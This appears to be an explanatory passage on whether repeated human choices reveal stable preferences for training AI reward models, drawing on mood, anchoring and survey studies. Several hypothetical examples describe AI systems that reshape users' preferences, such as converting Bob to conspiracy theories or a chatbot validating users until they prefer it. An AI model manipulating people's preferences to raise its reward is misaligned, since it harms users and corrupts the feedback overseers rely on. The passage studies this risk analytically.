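The researchers also looked for changes in how people decided. They fitted a separate statistical model to each person's 60 choices in each session, then measured how often two of a person's models would choose the same patient, with a correction for chance similar to kappa. The correlation between this agreement and the time between sessions was −0.12, a small effect, so models from sessions further apart agreed slightly less. This trend is more informative than the level of agreement, because two models fitted to only 60 choices each would disagree somewhat even if the person's preferences were fixed, but that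 disagreement should not increase with the time between sessions.

Next, Keswani and colleagues divided people into four groups by whether they were above or below the median on each kind of stability:

| People | Repeated choices | Fitted models | Pattern across sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 147 | Stable | Stable | Relied increasingly on their most important feature |
| 49 | Stable | Unstable | Did the same, but started with a wider range of features |
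| 55 | Unstable | Stable | Used many features throughout |
| 153 | Unstable | Unstable | Used many features, with shifting weights |

The fitted weights for the last group could have jumped around because its members kept changing their minds or because they answered randomly. The measure of shifting weights adds up the changes from session to session, whatever their cause, so it can only rise over time. The researchers say that this group may have answered more randomly. Its members also took less time over each comparison than the 55 people in the third group.

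People whose choices were less stable were harder to predict. For models trained on each person's own choices with the Bradley-Terry method, the error rate was 0.16 higher on average in the least stable group than in the most stable one. With a GPT-2 language model trained on everyone's choices together, the gap was only 0.05, but this model made more errors for every group than the individual models did. Higher error alone doesn't distinguish random error from a real change of preference, since both make choices harder to predict.

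A better test is whether the error grows over time. Keswani and colleagues trained models on one session and tested them on later ones. For the least stable group, the error rose significantly with the number of comparisons since training in three cases out of four, as expected if preferences were changing. But for models trained on the first session, a regression estimated that this group's error was already about 24% at the start of the next session, compared with 14% for the most stable group. The later rise was smaller than that gap. Some preferences may have changed in the roughly two days between the sessions, but noisy answers probably explain more of the difference.

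The study also gives a reason not to treat stable choices as a full account of what people care about. Participants who finished all five sessions rated how much each feature had influenced them. The gap between these ratings and the weights inferred from their choices was largest in the two groups with stable choices. People in these groups seemed to rely on a few features but said more had mattered. The difference between groups was only borderline significant, and two other ways of comparing choices with self-reports found no clear difference. Still, the study found no sign that people with steadier choices describe their reasons more accurately.

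All of this concerns laypeople making hypothetical decisions over a week or so. Larger changes could easily appear over months.

### When a changed answer should count

Even a method that identified every real change would not show which changes a reward model should follow. The 196 people with stable choices in the kidney study generally relied on fewer features as the sessions went on. They may have been tired and stopped reading everything, which would make their earlier choices the better guide. But the later choices would be better if making so many decisions had helped them work out what mattered most. Keswani and colleagues consider both explanations and say that choices alone aren't enough to tell which is right, because they don't show why someone changed.

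The timing of a change in someone's choices can help distinguish fatigue from learning. Fatigue should build up during a session and ease before the next one, while the effects of learning should carry over. But timing may not show what kind of learning occurred. A person who thinks harder about fairness and decides to ignore patients' criminal records may make the same sequence of choices as someone who merely discovers that ignoring the records makes the task quicker. Many people would want an AI system to follow the change that came from thinking about fairness and disregard the one that came from finding a shortcut.

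Measuring preferences can also change them. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, review evidence that after choosing between options, people often value the chosen one more and the rejected one less, mainly when their original preference was weak or uncertain. Asking someone to choose may therefore help create the preference that researchers record in the next session. Researchers need extra sessions to separate slips from changes, but each session gives this effect another chance to occur. A person could make the same choice ten times because the first choice, made almost at random, shifted their preference toward that option.

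### Choosing between earlier and later preferences

Suppose Alice has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) uses this example to show why designers can't avoid choosing whose preferences count. The assistant can follow Alice's earlier preference by refusing or her later one by ordering the food. Asking her to wait a day is a compromise, but somebody still has to decide how long the wait should be and who makes the final decision.

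Carroll and colleagues extend the standard formal model of reinforcement learning, in which the world is in some state, the AI takes an action, the state changes, and a fixed reward function scores what happened. They add the person's cognitive state, written θ (theta), which includes anything that affects how the person evaluates events, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each θ has its own reward function R_θ, and the AI's actions can change θ as well as the state of the world. They call a situation normatively ambiguous if no single way of acting is best according to every θ that the person could reach.

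In an example from Carroll and colleagues, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob doesn't want to see them and scores the first exposure at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who scores each further exposure at +100. If the system maximises the total of the scores Bob gives at the time, it should convert him whenever it plans more than two steps ahead. If only his original evaluation counts, it should leave him alone. The scores alone don't determine which approach is right. Carroll and colleagues point out that the influence may seem desirable in a different situation with the same scores. For instance, Bob could dislike exercise until a coach gets him to take it up.

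They compare eight ways of deciding whose evaluation counts:

| Objective | Evaluation that counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each moment | Can reward making people easier to please |
| Final reward | The person's at the end | Ignores earlier objections |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Can lock in early preferences |
| Natural shifts reward | Those the person would have had without the AI | Rules out helping people improve on that path, yet can still allow unwanted influence |
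| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each moment, provided the AI leaves their development unchanged | May permit little except inaction |
| Myopic reward | The person's now, with no planning ahead | Can still favour influence that pays off at once, such as clickbait |
| Privileged reward | One that designers judge correct | Requires designers to know which is correct |
| ParetoUD | All the evaluations the person could come to have, none of which may prefer inaction | May permit only inaction |

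Training a reward model on a person's choices and then using it unchanged can amount to the third option, initial reward. Carroll and colleagues show that this can still create an incentive to influence the person, even though changing their preferences doesn't change the reward function. Suppose Derek longs to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. A system that maximises his initial reward would push him into poetry and keep him there, however unhappy he became. A therapy chatbot that learned its reward model while a user endorsed unhealthy patterns of thought might go on encouraging them after the user began to doubt them.

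These are toy examples, and the conflicts in them depend on the numbers that Carroll and colleagues chose. But in general, the choice between earlier and later preferences is hard to avoid. Even averaging them requires choosing weights, and equal weights are as much a choice as any others.

If a person makes the same choices in every session, it doesn't matter which session the developer uses, at least for the questions asked and the period covered. This is a reason to prefer repeated choices to a single round. But the agreement covers only the states the person was in during those sessions. Bob could have rejected conspiracy theories consistently for a year before the system converted him. Afterwards he might choose them just as consistently, so periodic retraining would confirm the new preference.

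### Preference changes caused by using AI

Experiments show that talking to a chatbot can shift what people say they want. In two experiments, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, asked people whether they would rather discuss a recent emotional experience with an AI or with a human stranger. They then assigned people to a five-minute text chat with one or the other, largely at random and regardless of their choice. The AI was GPT-4o in one experiment and Claude Opus 4.6 in the other. Afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked to an AI said they would choose an AI next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a human. Random error can't easily explain this gap, because it should affect both groups in much the same way.

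Most of the gap seems to come from people who talked to a human and became more willing to do so again, rather than from people who had wanted a human switching to AI. In the AI group, about 68% had chosen an AI at the start, by the researchers' counts, and that share rose by only about two points. In the human group, the share choosing an AI fell from about 62% to 45.5%. People in that group found their partners less judgmental than they had expected, which may be why. The questions before and after the chat differed slightly, so the comparison between the groups is more reliable than the comparison over time.

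A preference reported right after a five-minute chat may be a first impression that soon fades. Shi and colleagues also ran a 28-day study with OpenAI, in which 981 people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The share who would choose an AI to discuss personal issues rose from 25.4% to 31.9%, while the share who would choose a human fell from 82.1% to 76.5%. People answered separately about AI and humans, so they could choose both.

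The effect depended on what they talked about. Shi and colleagues had randomly assigned people to personal topics, non-personal topics or whatever they liked:

| Topic | Would choose AI, day 1 | Would choose AI, day 28 |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% | 43.2% |
| Open-ended | 24.9% | 34.4% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% | 19.0% |

Everyone in the study used ChatGPT, so the overall rise could have had an outside cause, such as news coverage that made people more comfortable with chatbots. Such coverage would presumably have affected all three groups, so the contrast between topics is better evidence that the conversations changed people's preferences. But 2,539 people enrolled, and the researchers excluded many for missing tasks or surveys, possibly at different rates in different groups, which could have skewed the comparison. The answers are also self-reports, and people may not seek support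 from the sources they name.

A group comparison like this partly solves the problem with two sessions. If people make random errors at the same rate on both days, those errors don't change the group's expected percentages, so a clear shift in one group but not in another suggests a real change of preference. The comparison doesn't identify which individuals changed, and it may understate how many did, because changes in opposite directions cancel out.

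Whether the new preference deserves more weight than the old one depends on how it arose. In the short experiments, people rated the AI as more supportive than they had expected, including those who had wanted a human. This looks like ordinary learning from experience, and a reward model should probably follow it. In the month-long study, people whose chatbot validated their feelings more often were more likely to prefer an AI at the end, even after the researchers accounted for their initial preference and assigned topic. This correlation may not be causal, because people who warm to a chatbot may also confide in it more and so receive more validation. But if validation does cause the shift, a company that trains its chatbot on users' approval could be teaching it to produce the preferences it is later rewarded for satisfying, and users might report those same preferences at every retest.

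## Choices that vary with mood

When a person's choices change between sessions by more than random error can explain, the cause may be just a temporary mood. Whether a reward model should reflect the change depends on how the mood affected the choice.

### Three ways mood can affect a choice

Suppose a man asks a chatbot for comments on chapters of his novel and chooses between a blunt critique and a gentle one. He usually picks the blunt one but tends to pick the gentle one when he feels low.

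A rater's mood might distort his judgment. For example, if he has argued with his landlord, everything he reads afterwards might sound hostile, and he might mark down a blunt critique as a result. Psychologists call this mood incidental because its cause is unrelated to the choice.

A feeling can also carry information about the options. If the blunt critique makes him uneasy because part of it is unfair, he has a reason to rate it lower, even if he can't yet identify the unfair part. Psychologists call feelings caused by the options themselves "integral".

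A writer's mood might also change what he has reason to want. On a bad day, a blunt critique makes him abandon the chapter, while a gentle one keeps him writing. His preference for gentle critiques on those days is state-dependent, but it isn't a mistake, and he could endorse it when he is cheerful too.

If moods only distort a person's judgment, the choices he repeats across moods are the ones the distortion didn't change. A reward model that predicts those choices, and makes the same predictions whatever his mood, is right to ignore mood. But if he has good reason to want gentler feedback on bad days, ignoring mood is a fault, because the model will score blunt critiques higher even on the days when they make him give up.

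His own consistency might also be misleading in that case. If he picks the blunt critique in every mood, he may be judging which critique is more accurate, or following the labelling instructions, rather than choosing the one he would want to receive that day.

Integral feelings, which come from the thing being judged, are less likely to change a choice on a retest. The unfair passage should make him uneasy whenever he reads it, so his choice can depend on that feeling and still stay the same across unrelated moods.

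His choices alone don't show which of these explanations is correct, because under each one he picks the gentle critique when his mood is low. Most of the experiments below concern incidental moods, which researchers can create with something plainly irrelevant to the choice, such as a film clip.

### Sadness and prices

*Heart Strings and Purse Strings* (Lerner, Small and Loewenstein, 2004) reports the best-known experiment. The researchers told 199 people, mostly students, that they were taking part in two unrelated studies. In the first, each person watched one of three four-minute clips, which showed a boy's mentor dying, a man using a filthy toilet, or fish on the Great Barrier Reef. Those who saw the sad or disgusting clip also wrote about how they would feel in that situation.

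The second study used a set of highlighter pens. Half of the participants already owned the set and made 28 choices between keeping it and taking cash, in amounts from $0.50 to $14. The others chose between receiving the set and receiving the same amounts. The researchers carried out one choice at random, so people had a reason to answer truthfully.

In the neutral group, owners valued the pens at $4.80 on average and non-owners at $3.70. People commonly value things more once they own them, which economists call the endowment effect. Sadness reversed the effect by lowering owners' prices and raising non-owners'. Lerner and colleagues had predicted this, theorizing that sad people want to change their circumstances and can do so by getting rid of something or acquiring something. Disgust lowered both prices. No participant guessed that the clip was meant to affect the prices.

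The test statistics imply that sadness lowered owners' prices by about 0.7 standard deviations and raised non-owners' prices by about 0.5. The second effect was only just statistically significant. Still, each price came from a series of pairwise comparisons with real money at stake, so the experiment is fairly close in form to reward-model annotators' task.

The rise in what sad people will pay has some further support. *Misery is not Miserly* (Cryder, Lerner and colleagues, 2008) linked it to sad people's focus on themselves. *The misery-is-not-miserly effect revisited* (Garg, Williams and Lerner, 2018) found it again in a new setting, even when people had another way to relieve a sense of loss. Combining the 2018 result with the original gave an effect of 0.43 standard deviations. If prices follow a bell curve, about 67% of sad people would set a price above the average for people in a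 neutral mood, instead of 50%. But the estimate combines only two results, and Lerner was an author of both papers. The effect of disgust looks weaker, since a later replication found that disgust did not change prices.

The price experiment put each person in only one mood, so it doesn't show how often an individual would switch. In *Disgust, Sadness, and Appraisal*, the same 24 people rated foods and household products after seeing disgusting, sad and neutral images. Their ratings depended on the emotion, and they disliked food more after the disgusting images than after the sad ones. However, the disgusting images also made people fairly sad, with an average sadness rating of 4.55, compared with 6.73 for the sad images and 1.48 for the neutral ones. Because the sample was small and the emotions overlapped, the study is modest evidence that mood changes an individual's preferences.

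### Risk-taking and other failed replications

Lerner and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which anger led to riskier choices and fear to more cautious ones. *Incidental emotions and financial risk-taking* (2026) reports a much larger experiment, with 7,000 people and real payoffs for risky choices. Some participants watched clips meant to make them calm, happy, afraid, sad, or a mixture of sad, angry and disgusted. A control group made the choices without watching anything, and another group only rated the clips. The clips strongly changed people's emotions, but the researchers found no effect on risk-taking.

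If the seven groups were about equal in size, each had roughly 1,000 people, enough to detect a difference of about 0.13 standard deviations most of the time. That is less than a third of the combined estimate for sadness and prices. The two results are compatible, since a sad person could pay more for pens without becoming more or less willing to gamble. The experiment was a weak test of anger, which it induced only in combination with other emotions. A replication of some of the earlier work on fear and anger supported an effect on people's general optimism about risks but not on their risk preferences.

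The evidence is weaker for the claim that disgust makes people behave less ethically. *Does Disgust Increase Unethical Behavior* (2021) reports no effect in replications of three experiments, which used three ways of inducing disgust and three measures of unethical behaviour with 1,239 people in total.

These failures make it hard to defend a general rule that moods change choices. But they concern averages, in which opposite changes cancel out. If sadness made half of the participants more cautious and the other half bolder by the same amount, the average would not change, but each participant would be less consistent across moods, which is what matters for a reward model of one person.

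As evidence from outside the laboratory, Lerner and colleagues cite two 2003 papers that found correlations between the weather, a proxy for mood, and stock market returns. Neither the weather nor a stock index measures a particular investor's mood or choices, so these correlations are very weak evidence about whether one person would choose differently on a gloomy day.

Film clips also produce mild feelings compared with hunger, pain, craving or rage. Loewenstein, who worked on the price experiment, describes a gap between "hot" states like these and "cold", calm ones. Calm people underestimate how differently they will choose in a hot state, and people in a hot state underestimate how much their wants will change when it passes. If this is right, asking the novelist on a good day which critique he wants on bad days won't fully settle the matter. He may predict that he can take blunt criticism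 because he can't fully recall, on a good day, what a bad day is like.

### Mood among annotators

Hettiachchi, Holcombe-James and colleagues (2023), in *How Crowd Worker Factors Influence Subjective Annotations*, interviewed nine online workers about labelling misogynistic tweets. One said his answers could depend on his mood that day. If he was thinking "I hate how sensitive the whole world is today", he might label a tweet as not hate speech. He also described himself as a supporter of free speech, so his mood may have strengthened a view he already held.

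Labelling can also affect the annotator's mood. Another worker said that labelling hate speech exhausted her, and she had to leave her computer every half hour or so. If her later labels differ from her earlier ones, the material she has just read may be the reason.

This testimony is useful, but it doesn't measure how much mood changes labels. In a separate part of the study, Hettiachchi and colleagues had 109 workers label tweets and answer questionnaires about their personality, moral identity and attitudes towards women, which would not record a passing mood. Several of the interviewed workers said they followed the instructions even when they disagreed with them, because requesters could refuse to pay them. Mood may have more influence when the instructions only ask which chatbot answer is better.

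In her master's dissertation, *Improving Annotator Selection in Active Learning*, Mortágua (2025) simulates annotators and assumes that their accuracy rises by 6% for each extra point of mood on a ten-point scale. She based this on studies of productivity, including one that linked each extra point of happiness to 12% higher productivity at work, and another in which people added two-digit numbers after a comedy clip or a sugary snack. She chose 6% as a cautious figure, partly because some of the 12% could come from working faster rather than more accurately.

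In Mortágua's simulation, choosing annotators partly by mood and fatigue reduced labelling errors. The simulation assumed that mood and fatigue affect accuracy, so it shows how a selection system could use mood if that were true, but it isn't evidence that it is true. The tasks also had correct answers, such as identifying a handwritten digit. A novelist might well misidentify fewer digits when he is happy, but being happy doesn't make his choice of a blunt critique more correct.

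In *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, Gârbacea (2026) argues that one user may want different answers depending on urgency, stress or emotional state, and that a static reward model can't capture this. The argument is plausible, but she doesn't measure the effect either. These three works therefore provide one worker's account of himself, an assumed number and an untested claim. They don't show how much, if at all, mood changes the comparisons used to train reward models.

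### When a preference reverses in low moods

To see how much an unrecorded mood could matter, suppose the novelist picks the blunt critique 80% of the time in a good mood and 20% of the time in a low one, and that three quarters of his sessions happen in good moods. These figures are invented, and the reversal is probably much larger than a film clip would produce.

Overall, he picks the blunt critique 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 65% of the time. A model without his mood as an input can do no better than always predicting "blunt", which is right 65% of the time. Adding his mood as an input can raise the accuracy to 80%, because the model can then predict "blunt" in good moods and "gentle" in low ones.

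His self-agreement depends on which sessions the researcher compares:

| Sessions compared | Calculation | Self-agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Same mood, good or low | 0.8² + 0.2² | 68% |
| One good, one low | 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 | 32% |
| Any two, chosen at random | 0.65² + 0.35² | 54.5% |

The 54.5% is close to the 50% that Ghafouri and colleagues associate with people who have no real preference. A developer who filters by consistency might therefore discard this man's choices, even though he has a strong preference in each mood.

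Keeping only the choices he repeats across a good-mood and a low-mood session wouldn't help. When he makes the same comparison in both sessions, he picks the blunt critique both times in 16% of cases and the gentle one both times in another 16%. The choices kept are split evenly, so a reward model trained on them would score the two critiques equally, as if he were indifferent.

Collecting data only in good moods would completely hide how the labeller's choices change with mood. His self-agreement would be 68%, and a model that always predicted "blunt" would correctly predict 80% of his new choices in good moods but only 20% in low moods. The data could end up limited to good moods by accident if people who feel low tend to skip labelling sessions.

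The more accurate model may not be the better guide to what he values. If low moods distort his judgment, the extra 15 percentage points come from predicting the distortion, and the less accurate model would be closer to the preference he would stand by. If his preference properly depends on his state, the extra accuracy is useful, and a chatbot that always gave him the blunt critique would usually give him the wrong one on bad days.

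### What a reward model learns from unrecorded moods

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's choices but is missing from the reward model's input. Examples include the identity of the annotator and the day of the week. Mood also fits this definition. The paper writes the utility of an option as u(a, z), where a is the option and z is the hidden context. A standard reward model gives each option only one score, so training has to combine the option's utilities under different values of z.

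A reward model trained with the Bradley-Terry formula provably ranks options by a voting rule called the Borda count. An option's Borda count is the average probability that the person prefers it to the other options. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons, spread evenly over all pairs, and a model flexible enough to give any option any score.

With only two options, the Borda count favours whichever one the person picks more often. With three, the result can be stranger. Suppose the novelist also compares a rambling critique, and that good moods now make up 60% of his sessions. In good moods he always ranks the critiques blunt, gentle, rambling. In low moods he ranks them gentle, rambling, blunt. His choices then look like this:

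| Critique | Chosen over blunt | Chosen over gentle | Chosen over rambling | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Gentle | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Rambling | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The reward model would give the gentle critique the highest score, although he picks the blunt one over it 60% of the time. If the developer left the rambling critique out of the data, the blunt one would score highest. So when the data doesn't record people's moods, the ranking of two answers can depend on which other answers people compared.

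A developer might prefer to rank answers by their average value across moods. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that standard training gives this ranking if the hidden context adds independent random noise to every option, drawn from the same fairly ordinary distribution. A mood that makes the novelist err haphazardly might come close to meeting this condition, but one that consistently favours gentle critiques doesn't, because it affects options differently.

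In that case, the comparisons may not contain enough information. Suppose again that three quarters of his sessions are in good moods, and that he always picks the critique worth more to him at the time. The blunt critique is worth one point more in good moods, and the gentle one is worth ten points more in low moods. On average, the gentle critique is better by 0.25 × 10 − 0.75 × 1 = 1.75 points. If its advantage in low moods were only one point, the blunt critique would be better on average by half a point. He would choose the blunt critique in three quarters of sessions either way, so the records would be identical.

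Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that no method that turns such comparisons into a single score per option can always rank the options by average worth, even with unlimited data. Asking him how strongly he prefers one critique might help, but "much better" could mean something different to him on a bad day, so his ratings might not be comparable across moods.

They propose a partial remedy, which they call distributional preference learning. Instead of one score, the model estimates a range of possible scores for each answer, for example a mean and a variance. They then calculate

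r² = variance of the mean scores / (variance of the mean scores + average variance within each answer's range).

A low r² suggests that hidden context has a large effect. A test of this used a dataset in which some annotators had judged which response was more helpful and others which was less harmful. The version of the method that estimates means and variances had an r² of 0.89 on the helpfulness data and 0.77 on the harmlessness data, but only 0.53 on the combined data, which didn't indicate which criterion each annotator had used.

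The same method could reveal that the value of some answers varies for reasons missing from the data. It wouldn't identify mood as the reason, because differences between annotators and careless choices can also widen the range of values it estimates for an answer. It also estimates each answer's range separately, so it wouldn't show that the gentle critique becomes more valuable in the same sessions where the blunt one becomes less valuable.

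Developers can still use the ranges to be cautious. Siththaranjan and colleagues ranked answers by a score near the bottom of each range instead of the average. They tested this on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful response. In one version of their method, the share of prompts on which the reward model preferred the harmful response fell from 32.1% to 13.4%, with no loss of accuracy in judging helpfulness. For the novelist, a cautious ranking would favour a critique that he finds acceptable in either mood over one that is excellent on good days and crushing on bad ones. That seems sensible for a chatbot with no information about his mood, though one with this information could give him the better critique each time.

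### Recording and varying mood

The simplest improvement is to ask annotators about their mood in each session and calculate self-agreement separately for sessions in the same mood and in different moods. This counts changes in either direction, so it would detect an effect even if sadness made some people want comfort and others want distraction. About 30 repeated pairs of each kind would usually be enough to detect a difference like the novelist's, 68% against 32%. Detecting a drop from 68% to 60% would take more than 500 of each, so researchers would have to pool data from many people.

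The timing of the mood question matters. *The Arithmetic of Emotion* cites research in which asking people to label their feelings made them think about the cause, and the feelings then stopped influencing their judgments of well-being. Lerner and colleagues avoided this by asking about emotions after people had set their prices. But an annotator who answers at the end of a session may be reporting a mood that the annotation work produced. A researcher could randomly assign half of the annotators to answer at the start and half at the end, then check whether the timing changes the results.

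People may feel low on days when they are also tired or working late, so recording mood alone doesn't show that it caused a different choice. To separate these causes, a researcher can show the same person a sad clip before some sessions and a neutral clip before others, in random order, and have them choose between the same pairs of answers each time. Repeating some pairs within each session would show how much of the difference between sessions is random error.

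The researcher can then remind people, in a random half of the sad sessions, that the clip may still be affecting their mood. If the novelist stops favouring the gentle critique after the reminder, his sadness had probably distorted his judgment. If he still favours it, a state-dependent preference becomes more likely, although some distortions may persist even when people know about them. The reminder might also cheer him up, so the researcher should check his mood again after he chooses.

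A developer can train one reward model with mood records and one without, then compare their accuracy on sessions from people in low moods. The developer should report this accuracy separately, because a model that fails on these sessions can still have high average accuracy when most sessions happen in good moods.

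## Repeated answers without a prior preference

The second premise is that repeated answers reflect a preference the person held before anyone asked. Survey researchers have long doubted that people whose answers change between interviews had such a preference. But the premise can also fail for people whose answers never change, because someone can make up a preference when first asked and then stick to it.

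### Non-attitudes and measurement error

In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse compared Americans' answers to the same political questions in interviews about two years apart. On several issues, people's earlier answers poorly predicted their later ones. Converse concluded that many of the answers were non-attitudes, which people gave more or less at random. According to Ghafouri and colleagues, people give such answers to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant, and the pattern of answers changes dramatically when a survey adds an "I don't know" option.

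Repetition can filter out non-attitudes, but a single retest leaves many in. Suppose 20% of people have a firm opinion on a two-way question and the rest flip a coin each time. In two interviews, 60% will give the same answer twice, but only a third of those will have a firm opinion. In five interviews, 25% will give the same answer every time, and four fifths of those will have a firm opinion.

Another political scientist, Christopher Achen, replied in 1975 that the instability came largely from vague questions, which measure people's opinions with a lot of error. Once he corrected for this error, the underlying opinions looked very stable.

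The two explanations are hard to distinguish. Suppose 70% of people give the same answer in any two interviews. Perhaps 40% have firm opinions and the other 60% flip coins. Or perhaps everyone has a stable leaning and gives the matching answer about 82% of the time. The two explanations then make these predictions:

| Interviews | Same answer every time, if some have opinions and others flip coins | Same answer every time, if everyone has a leaning and makes errors |
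|---|---|---|
| 2 | 70% | 70% |
| 3 | 55% | 55% |
| 5 | 44% | 36% |
| 10 | 40% | 13% |

Three interviews can't separate these two explanations, though they are enough to separate error from gradual change. A researcher would need more interviews or a different kind of evidence.

In 2008, Stephen Ansolabehere and colleagues averaged people's answers to many questions on the same broad issue and found that the averages were much more stable over time than the answers to single questions. Averaging cancels random errors and so reveals any stable leaning, but if people had answered entirely at random, their average would predict their later answers no better than a single answer would. The result is therefore good evidence that many people hold lasting political views. However, a person can have a stable leaning on government spending in general and no opinion about a particular programme. An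 annotator could likewise have a lasting taste for reassuring answers and still have no preference between the two answers on the screen.

Ghafouri and colleagues expect non-attitudes to be less of a problem when people make ordinary comparisons of chatbot answers than when they judge qualities such as political neutrality, appropriateness or emotional support.

### Preferences made while answering

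Some people have no preference until they are asked for one. The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found evidence of this in 1971 by asking people both to choose between gambles and to put prices on them. People often chose a gamble with a high chance of a modest win, yet put a higher price on one with a small chance of a large win. If they had been reporting a ranking they already had, both methods should have produced the same order. Slovic later argued that people often build a preference while answering, from whatever considerations seem relevant at the time. A common explanation for the gambles is that people think more about the odds when they choose and more about the prize when they name a price.

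A preference constructed in this way can be perfectly repeatable. Someone could always choose the safer gamble but always price the riskier one higher. A retest using either method alone would then show 100% self-agreement.

The political scientist John Zaller proposed that people hold a mixture of considerations on a topic and answer from whichever ones come to mind. Suppose a man has three reasons to prefer a reassuring answer and one to prefer a blunt one. If he chooses based on a single reason each time, and each is equally likely to occur to him, he will pick the reassuring answer 75% of the time and make the same choice on two occasions 62.5% of the time. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that a choice made in 75% of contexts is a weak preference, and that training a reward model on it can be defensible.

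If the wording of a question always brings the same reason to mind, a person will give the same answer every time. A change of mood might bring other reasons to mind, but a retest normally keeps the wording the same.

### Sorting contradictory ratings by cause

Ghafouri and colleagues tried to separate non-attitudes from constructed preferences in PRISM, the dataset of rated chatbot conversations. They took the 44 exact repeats that people had scored at least 15 points apart and judged the likely cause of each:

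| Judged cause | Cases | Average gap in scores |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | 36.5 |
| Constructed preference | 14 | 33.1 |
| Error in doing the task | 4 | 31.0 |
| Real but unsettled preference | 1 | 22.0 |

One person scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers called this a non-attitude because they couldn't think of any preference that would explain the scores. They classified another person's scores of 87 and 54 for a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model as a constructed preference, since the answer could seem either balanced or evasive. The task errors included a score of 47 for a reply that merely repeated the prompt. The same person had scored that reply 1 another time.

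The classification depends heavily on the researchers' sense of what people could plausibly care about. They classified all 18 contradictions over generic content, such as greetings, as non-attitudes. But they had assumed that greetings give people little to have a preference about, so the result partly restates the assumption. The person who rated the greeting may have been bored, confused by the slider, or comparing the greeting with other replies, and none of these is quite the same as having no attitude.

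The table includes only contradictions, so it would also leave out someone who gave the greeting 80 points every time without having a preference about it. If people with no preference picked scores completely at random, about 28% of their repeated scores would still fall within 15 points of each other, so the 25 visible non-attitudes would imply about ten more among the answers that looked consistent. Many more would go undetected if people had a habit such as giving every harmless reply 80.

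### Arbitrary starting points and orderly answers

*Coherent Arbitrariness* (Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, 2003) reports experiments in which people's answers followed a sensible pattern around a fairly arbitrary starting point. In one, 55 business students were asked whether they would buy each of six products at a price equal to the last two digits of their social security number. They then stated the most they would pay for each. Some of the answers could lead to a real purchase.

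Students whose digits were in the top fifth offered $56 on average for a cordless keyboard, while those in the bottom fifth offered $16. Yet over 95% of the students valued the keyboard more than a cordless trackball, and the better wine more than the ordinary one. They seemed to know which product in each pair was better, but not how much either was worth to them.

Ariely and colleagues suggest that people begin with a range of acceptable prices. Suppose a woman would pay somewhere between $5 and $30 for an ordinary wine, and she is first asked whether she would pay $25, a price chosen arbitrarily. She might say yes or no, because the price is within her range. If she says yes, she will also agree to pay $25 for a better wine and, if asked to name prices, will name ones above $25 for both. Her later answers are consistent with each other because the first one constrains them.

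In an experiment on whether experience would correct the effect of a starting price, 132 people heard an unpleasant 30-second noise. Some were asked whether they would hear it again for 10 cents, others were asked about 50 cents, and the rest were given no price. Everyone then stated, in nine rounds, the least they would accept to hear the noise for 10, 30 or 60 seconds. The average was about 40 cents after the low price and 60 cents after the high one. Both groups asked for more when the noise lasted longer, in similar proportions. The gap between them didn't close over the nine rounds, even though people could hear the noise again whenever their price was low enough.

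In another experiment, people heard three different noises, each with its own suggested price. One group saw 10, 50 and then 90 cents, and the other saw the same prices in reverse. For the last noise, the group that had just seen 90 cents asked for 45 cents on average, while the group that had just seen 10 asked for 63. The first suggestion apparently had more influence than the most recent one.

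Prices like these are orderly, and a reward model trained on them could predict new answers well. But the random digits correlated with the students' prices at only 0.32 to 0.52, so they accounted for about 10–27% of the variation. The rest may include real differences in taste, differences in income and careless answers.

It's also unclear how much the finding applies to pairwise comparisons. In another noise experiment, Ariely and colleagues used digits from people's social security numbers to suggest a price, then had them rank the noise among ten other annoyances, such as missing a bus. The digits changed the prices people asked for but had no detectable effect on the ranking. This suggests that comparisons between a good answer and a bad one are fairly safe from arbitrary influence. The risk may be greater when the answers have different strengths. An annotator who agrees that one answer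 is kinder and the other more accurate still has to decide how much accuracy to give up for kindness, and that decision could be as arbitrary as the prices in the experiment.

### Weaker results in a replication

Maniadis, Tufano and List (2014), in *One Swallow Doesn't Make a Summer*, repeated the nine-round noise experiment with 116 students in Bologna. The average price was 25.2 cents after the high suggestion and 19.6 cents after the low one. This difference of about 29% was roughly half as large as the original and wasn't statistically significant. The effect was about 0.26 standard deviations, compared with about 0.94 in the original. The researchers capped answers above 100 cents, as the original study had, and the difference disappeared without the cap.

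In *Forthcoming in the American Economic Review*, a post on a research methods blog, Uri, Joe and Leif (2013) argued that this wasn't really a failed replication. Nearly half of the prices in Bologna were 10 cents or less, which left little room for a low suggestion to reduce them. The results were also compatible with an effect as large as 0.64 standard deviations. The bloggers added that other researchers had successfully repeated the experiment with social security numbers and real purchases, and that one of them finds the same effect in his class every year.

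The Bologna experiment was too imprecise to rule out a sizeable effect, but the original estimate was probably too high. The average of the two estimates, weighted by precision, is about 0.6 standard deviations. Maniadis and colleagues report that the original data no longer exist.

A smaller effect would mean that people's valuations were less arbitrary. But it would not make orderly answers better evidence of a prior preference in any particular case, because a person can be consistent with their first answer wherever it came from. All nine rounds also took place in one session of about 25 minutes, so the original experiment doesn't show whether an arbitrary price would last until a retest weeks later.

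### Remembering an earlier choice

Memory can carry an arbitrary choice from one session to the next. Suppose a man has no preference between the two options in any pair and picks at random in the first session. In the second, he remembers half of his choices and repeats them, and picks at random for the rest. He will match his earlier answers 75% of the time, about as well as many real annotators do. Varying his mood won't reveal his lack of preferences if he remembers his choices equally well in every mood.

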